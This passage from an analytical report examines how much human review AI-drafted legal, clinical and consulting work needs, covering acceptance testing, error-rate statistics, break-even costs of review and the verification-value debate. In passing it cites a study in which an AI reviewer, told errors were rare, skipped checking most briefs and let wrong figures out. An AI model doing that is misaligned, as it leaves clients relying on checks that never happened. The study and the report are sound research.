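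The department said that the substance of the review stood and that its recommendations had not changed. This is only limited reassurance. The recommendations may have rested on other evidence, such as Deloitte's examination of the computer system, but removing the false references does not show that the remaining evidence was sufficient or that Deloitte found every fault in the penalty system. Anyone can check a library catalogue to see whether a cited paper exists, but finding a fault that Deloitte missed would require repeating part of the review.

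### How checkable the work is

Mechanical checks work best where a reliable record exists outside the draft. Accountants have ledgers and bank statements, and lawyers have case-law databases. A clinic may have only a recording of the patient's visit, and a management consultant may have no comparable record to check a recommendation against.

| Work | What a program can check | What needs expert judgement | Who is harmed by an omission |
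|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | Whether cases exist, quotations match and dates agree with the file | Whether the authorities support the argument, and whether a controlling case or risk is missing | The client, who may lose a claim or accept an unknown liability |
| Clinical notes | Whether drug names, doses and test results match the patient's record | Whether the note includes everything that matters from the consultation | The patient, especially when another clinician relies on the note |
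| Accounts | Whether totals balance and figures match their supporting records | Whether estimates are reasonable and all transactions are in the books | Investors, lenders and others who rely on the accounts |
| Consulting reports | Whether sources exist, quotations match and calculations are correct | Whether the evidence supports the advice, and whether the review examined the right things | The client and anyone affected by its decisions, such as jobseekers who lose benefits |

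## Deciding how much checking a use needs

A tool good enough for sorting old contracts may be far too unreliable for drafting a court filing. Benchmarks can narrow the choice of tool, but a firm has to test the tool on the firm's own work to decide how much checking each use needs. This section uses the example of a law firm that wants a model to summarise supply contracts for clients who are buying companies.

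### An acceptance procedure

1. **Name the use and its worst plausible error.** For the contract summaries, this might be a missed clause that lets a major customer cancel once the company changes hands.
2. **List the types of error.** The list should include invented clauses, wrong dates and amounts, misread clauses and omissions.
3. **Test the tool on past work.** Run it on contracts from finished matters and compare its summaries with what the lawyers found.
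4. **Estimate the residual error.** This is the share of summaries that still contain a serious error after the checks the firm actually plans to make.
5. **Compare that with the people who do the work now.** Grade their summaries, after their usual review, by the same standard.
6. **Set the level of review.** The options run from spot checks to having a lawyer reread every contract.
7. **Keep sampling.** Check a random selection of finished summaries, and repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the tool.

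The use has to be narrow because accuracy varies so much between tasks. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of financial document work. Every model was 100% accurate at copying fixed items out of fund documents, but accuracy averaged 80% at checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions, and one model scored only 32% on that task.

Testing on past work makes omissions much easier to find. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, points out that nothing in a draft shows what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. In a finished matter, lawyers have already done that work, though they may have made mistakes too. One of Ahuja's answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third seemed perfect because it had made the same mistake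 as the key. A lawyer should therefore reread the contract wherever the tool and the old file disagree.

The firm should set a separate limit for each serious type of error before it sees the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends this because a high average can hide errors in the few items that matter most. A tool that gets 99% of clauses right might still miss every cancellation clause.

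One good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and instructions, and 57 passed a demonstration, meaning one fully correct run on one case. Only 32 passed a stricter test requiring at least 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, consistent answers, genuine citations, and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones.

If 5% of summaries contain a serious error and the planned checks catch 80% of those, 1% of summaries will still contain one. Published catch rates can provide a first estimate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. An agent running on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its flags were real errors. If the firm plans several checks, it can't simply multiply their miss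 rates, because the checks may miss the same errors, as in the forty-citation example.

The firm should also measure how many errors its checks catch under realistic conditions. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it did not check 29 of 40 briefs at all, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may behave differently, but a catch rate from a careful trial could greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch once they have heard that the tool is nearly always right.

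### How many documents to test

Suppose the firm tests the tool on 100 contracts and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At an error rate of 3%, the chance is about 5%, so a tool that bad would still pass one test in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, the firm can rule out only rates above about 3%. In general:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of documents, if none has an error

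Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 1,500 participants had a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 500.

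A single error makes the required sample much larger:

| Error rate to rule out | Documents needed with no errors | Documents needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | About 300 | About 470 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

A firm that summarises 300 contracts a year would need ten years to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and the vendor would have replaced the model many times by then. For errors that rare, a firm usually has to keep checking or accept a risk it can't measure.

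The rule assumes that graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. If the firm's graders find only 80% of serious errors, the limit after 100 apparently clean summaries rises from 3% to 3.75%. The rule also assumes that the documents are independent and resemble future work. Contracts based on one template aren't independent, so checking a hundred of them is closer to running one test than a hundred.

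If a sample of summaries contains no errors, the firm can estimate an upper limit on how often the same tool is likely to fail on similar contracts. The firm needs that estimate to set a level of review, even though it doesn't prove that the next summary is right. Williams doubts that such statistics apply to AI drafts at all, because every generated document is unique. But Williams also calls for published failure rates for each legal task, which would be of little use if this objection were correct.

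### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a serious error costs $20,000, and reviewing a summary costs $300 and catches 80% of serious errors. If a share p of the summaries contain a serious error, each review prevents an average loss of p × 0.8 × $20,000, or $16,000 × p. This is more than the review costs when p is above 300/16,000, or about 1.9%.

| Summaries with a serious error | Cost per 1,000 without review | Cost per 1,000 with review |
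|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $340,000 |
| 1.875% | $375,000 | $375,000 |
| 3% | $600,000 | $420,000 |

The last column includes $300,000 for the reviews and $20,000 for each error they miss. This calculation is a form of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also applies to deciding when to send an answer for review. Under that model, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss it would prevent.

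To justify skipping review, the firm would have to show that the error rate is below 1.9%. By the rule of three, that takes a test of about 160 summaries with no errors, so an error-free test of 100 isn't enough.

The 80% catch rate is probably the least certain number in the calculation. Fox and colleagues note that family doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions. At a catch rate of 30%, review is worthwhile only if at least 5% of documents contain a serious error. A catch rate that low would be a reason to look for a better check rather than to skip checking.

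Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, as happened in the image-search experiment. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual reviewers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in that case, so adding a second reader may not solve the problem.

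Reviewers can also introduce errors, so Lonkar recommends recording how often they change something that was already correct. If they introduce a serious error into 0.5% of summaries, that adds $100 to the average cost of a review and raises the break-even rate to 2.5%. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who have other work waiting, so time spent on one draft delays the rest. If reviewers introduce no errors but the delay costs another $200 per review, the break-even rate is 3.1%.

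A firm can save money by reviewing only the riskiest output, but it needs a way to identify that output. Ahuja set a limit of 1% on the share of items still wrong after review. When a tool gave no confidence scores, people had to check everything. When it had to cite sources and state its confidence, they had to check about 49% of items, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 configurations. Adding a self-check lowered the share people had to check to 44%, but it nearly doubled the running time, and the limit held in only 16 configurations.

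Two tools with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

A better model may shorten reviews without reducing errors in the finished documents. Lijo derives this for a reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from missed errors. As the model improves, this reviewer spends less time checking, and the share of documents that go out with an error stays the same. That share falls only once errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, each tenfold fall in the error rate saves about 12 minutes of checking, whether from 10% to 1% or from 50% to 5%. The exact result depends on assumptions about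 how quickly people find errors, but it is a good reason to measure errors in the finished work as well as in the model's drafts.

The same model suggests that a firm unsure of the error rate should assume a high one. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 34 minutes per document, counting the harm from missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7.

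### Rare disasters, third parties and legal duties

An average loss of $20,000 can include a few much larger losses. Suppose that missing one type of clause would cost $5 million. A $300 review that catches 80% of these errors pays for itself if more than about 1 summary in 13,000 misses the clause. To show that the rate is lower, a firm would need about 40,000 summaries without this error. An ordinary firm couldn't run that test, so it should check every contract for that clause, however well the tool has performed. Searching for one type of clause should also cost less than a full review.

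The calculation also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to losing $5,000 for certain. That may be reasonable for a large, insured company. A small firm that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should pay for more checking than the average loss justifies.

Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the firm. If an error that costs the firm $20,000 costs other people a further $60,000, the total loss is $80,000 and review is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.5%. At a rate of 1%, the firm would save money by skipping review, but other people would lose more than the firm saved. Patients face a similar risk when a doctor signs an AI-written note without checking it.

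This is one reason for legal duties to check, which can apply however rare the errors are. If the only loss were the median payment of $3,000 in the US hallucination cases, a $300 review that caught 80% of invented cases would pay for itself only if more than 12.5% of filings contained one. Where a duty to check applies, a lawyer can't skip the review below that rate and budget for the fines instead. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation together cost more than the checks. That is plausible for established firms, but much less so for someone who files a single case without a lawyer.

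### Human error as a standard

Demanding perfection from a tool makes little sense if the people now doing the work make mistakes. In the fairest comparison, graders judge finished documents produced with and without AI, after the usual checks on each, without knowing which are which. The lawyers in the Vals AI research report worked under artificial conditions, so their results are no substitute for those of a firm's own staff.

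The comparison should include time as well as errors. Lijo divides the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per document but lets through three extra errors per hundred documents, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% were right. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

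Most firms can reliably detect only large differences between the tool's error rate and their lawyers'. If lawyers make a serious error in 3% of summaries and the tool in 2%, a firm would need about 3,800 summaries from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A lawyer and a tool with the same error rate can also pose different risks. A lawyer may occasionally overlook a clause, but a tool that misreads a standard clause may misread it in every contract that contains it, so all its errors could fall on one client. Williams cites testimony at a New York hearing that AI tools are "confidently wrong" and that people see them as more reliable, which could make their errors harder to catch.

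A tool can also make fewer errors than the staff and still need review. If lawyers make serious errors in 4% of summaries and the tool in 3%, the firm should probably use the tool. But 3% is above the break-even rate of 1.9%, so the firm should pay for the reviews too.

### Sampling after deployment

If the firm picks five finished summaries at random each week and has a lawyer reread the full contracts, it will have checked 260 summaries after a year. If none has a serious error, the firm can be fairly confident that the rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%. If the vendor changed the model halfway through the year, only 130 of those summaries came from the new version, and the limit for that version is 2.3%. The firm should therefore save the original test and run it again after each update.

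*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

The American Bar Association advises that good experience with a tool may justify lighter checking. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that a vendor may change the model, the search system or the software that reads documents between a lawyer's test and the real work. It accepts sample tests as support for a first pass through a set of contracts, but only if they are recent and use the same tool and kind of documents as the matter itself.

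The sample should include summaries that reviewers approved without changes. As Williams warns, a high approval rate may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient, and only an independent check can show which.

### Light review or full verification

Some lawyers and commentators expect dependable tools to need only light review. Artificial Lawyer imagines a point at which a lawyer gives an agent's work "a quick once-over to be sure". It judged in September 2026 that the tools weren't yet good enough for that, but that they wouldn't have to reach 99.9% first.

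*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal website Slaw, argues more fully that the need for checking is no reason to avoid AI. It says checking AI is nothing new, because lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and partners' drafts. It adds that editing a mediocre draft is quicker than writing from scratch, and that people also misstate judgments and forget to update their cases. Thomson Reuters' own test supports the point about speed, since Alexander reports that CoCounsel Legal finished each of the six-hour tasks in less than eight minutes.

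The best reply to the Slaw article is that AI drafts need a different kind of checking. A practising lawyer who commented on the article points out that textbooks and case-law databases lead to real cases, whereas a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that a model invented. The commenter adds that lawyers also have to check for what the AI left out. The article also weakens its own argument by claiming both that lawyers verify everything and that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. If the second claim is true, light review of AI research would often mean no review.

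Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, takes nearly the opposite position. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any gain in efficiency brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a short commentary, gives this as a formula:

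net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

Yuvaraj's reasons are that models don't understand whether a statement is true, that users can't see how a model reached its answer, and that lawyers have a strict duty not to mislead the court. Mistakes also do more harm as people trust AI more. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes Yuvaraj's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's value to legal practice because they underestimate the cost of verification. But in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and accepts that AI can be useful in some contexts.

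The formula doesn't show that checking cancels out the time saved. If a tool takes eight minutes to draft a memo that would take a lawyer six hours, and the lawyer checks it in two hours, the firm saves nearly four hours. If the lawyer has to repeat all the research to look for omissions, the firm saves almost nothing. Some of the checking would also have happened if a junior lawyer had written the memo, so only the extra checking should be subtracted from the time saved. Yuvaraj's evidence of unreliability includes the rates that Magesh and colleagues measured in 2024, which are now out of date.

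The best figures on checking time come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks in many occupations. Lijo reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft. Even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit experts using GPT-5 to about 3.6 times their normal speed. After including the time experts needed to redo failed drafts, the GDPval paper estimates a gain of only 1.12 to 1.39 times. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Checking and repairs cancelled most, but not all, of that advantage. Current models are well ahead of GPT-5 and should need fewer repairs.

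Even when AI writes better drafts, people still need time to read them. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that legal work can go only as fast as lawyers and judges can understand it, unless they give up adequate oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many firms will give up that oversight, because as AI gets cheaper and experts' time gets more expensive, firms have a growing incentive to use AI's work without verifying it.

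Others think the answer depends on how easy each task is to check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) says that verification takes little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. Ahuja concludes that a tool can be worth using even if people review all its output, provided that checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as it does when copying figures from a document. The tool isn't worth using when checking takes nearly as much thought as deciding. Williams suggests dividing a job into parts and using AI only for the parts that lawyers can check and where they have evidence that it is reliable. If checking still takes too much effort, the lawyer can decline the work, do it without AI, check everything anyway, or check what is practical and accept the remaining risk.

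This approach is difficult because some tasks look easier to check than they are. A lawyer can compare the clauses quoted in a contract summary with the original in a few minutes, but making sure that no important clause is missing may mean rereading the whole contract. A firm that considers only the quick check will rely on the tool too much. Even so, judging each task separately fits the evidence best, because accuracy and the effort of checking vary greatly between tasks.

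### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The Slaw article criticises Yuvaraj for having no measurements of how long lawyers spend on each part of their work, but it doesn't provide any either. The trial with law students comes closest to testing the paradox. Vincent AI made the students more productive without clearly increasing hallucinations, which counts against the strongest form of the paradox, but the researchers didn't vary how much the students checked.

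A more decisive trial would randomly assign practising lawyers to do the same tasks without AI, with AI and a quick review, or with AI and full verification. The researchers would record the total time, including checking. Other lawyers would examine the work for errors and omissions without knowing how it was produced.

If AI-assisted work that got a quick review had as few serious errors as work done without AI, that would support light review. If full verification took as long as working without AI, Yuvaraj would be right. Different results for contract summaries and research memos would favour choosing the level of checking for each task. Repeating the trial with a more accurate model would show whether the added accuracy saved lawyers time, made their documents safer, or both.
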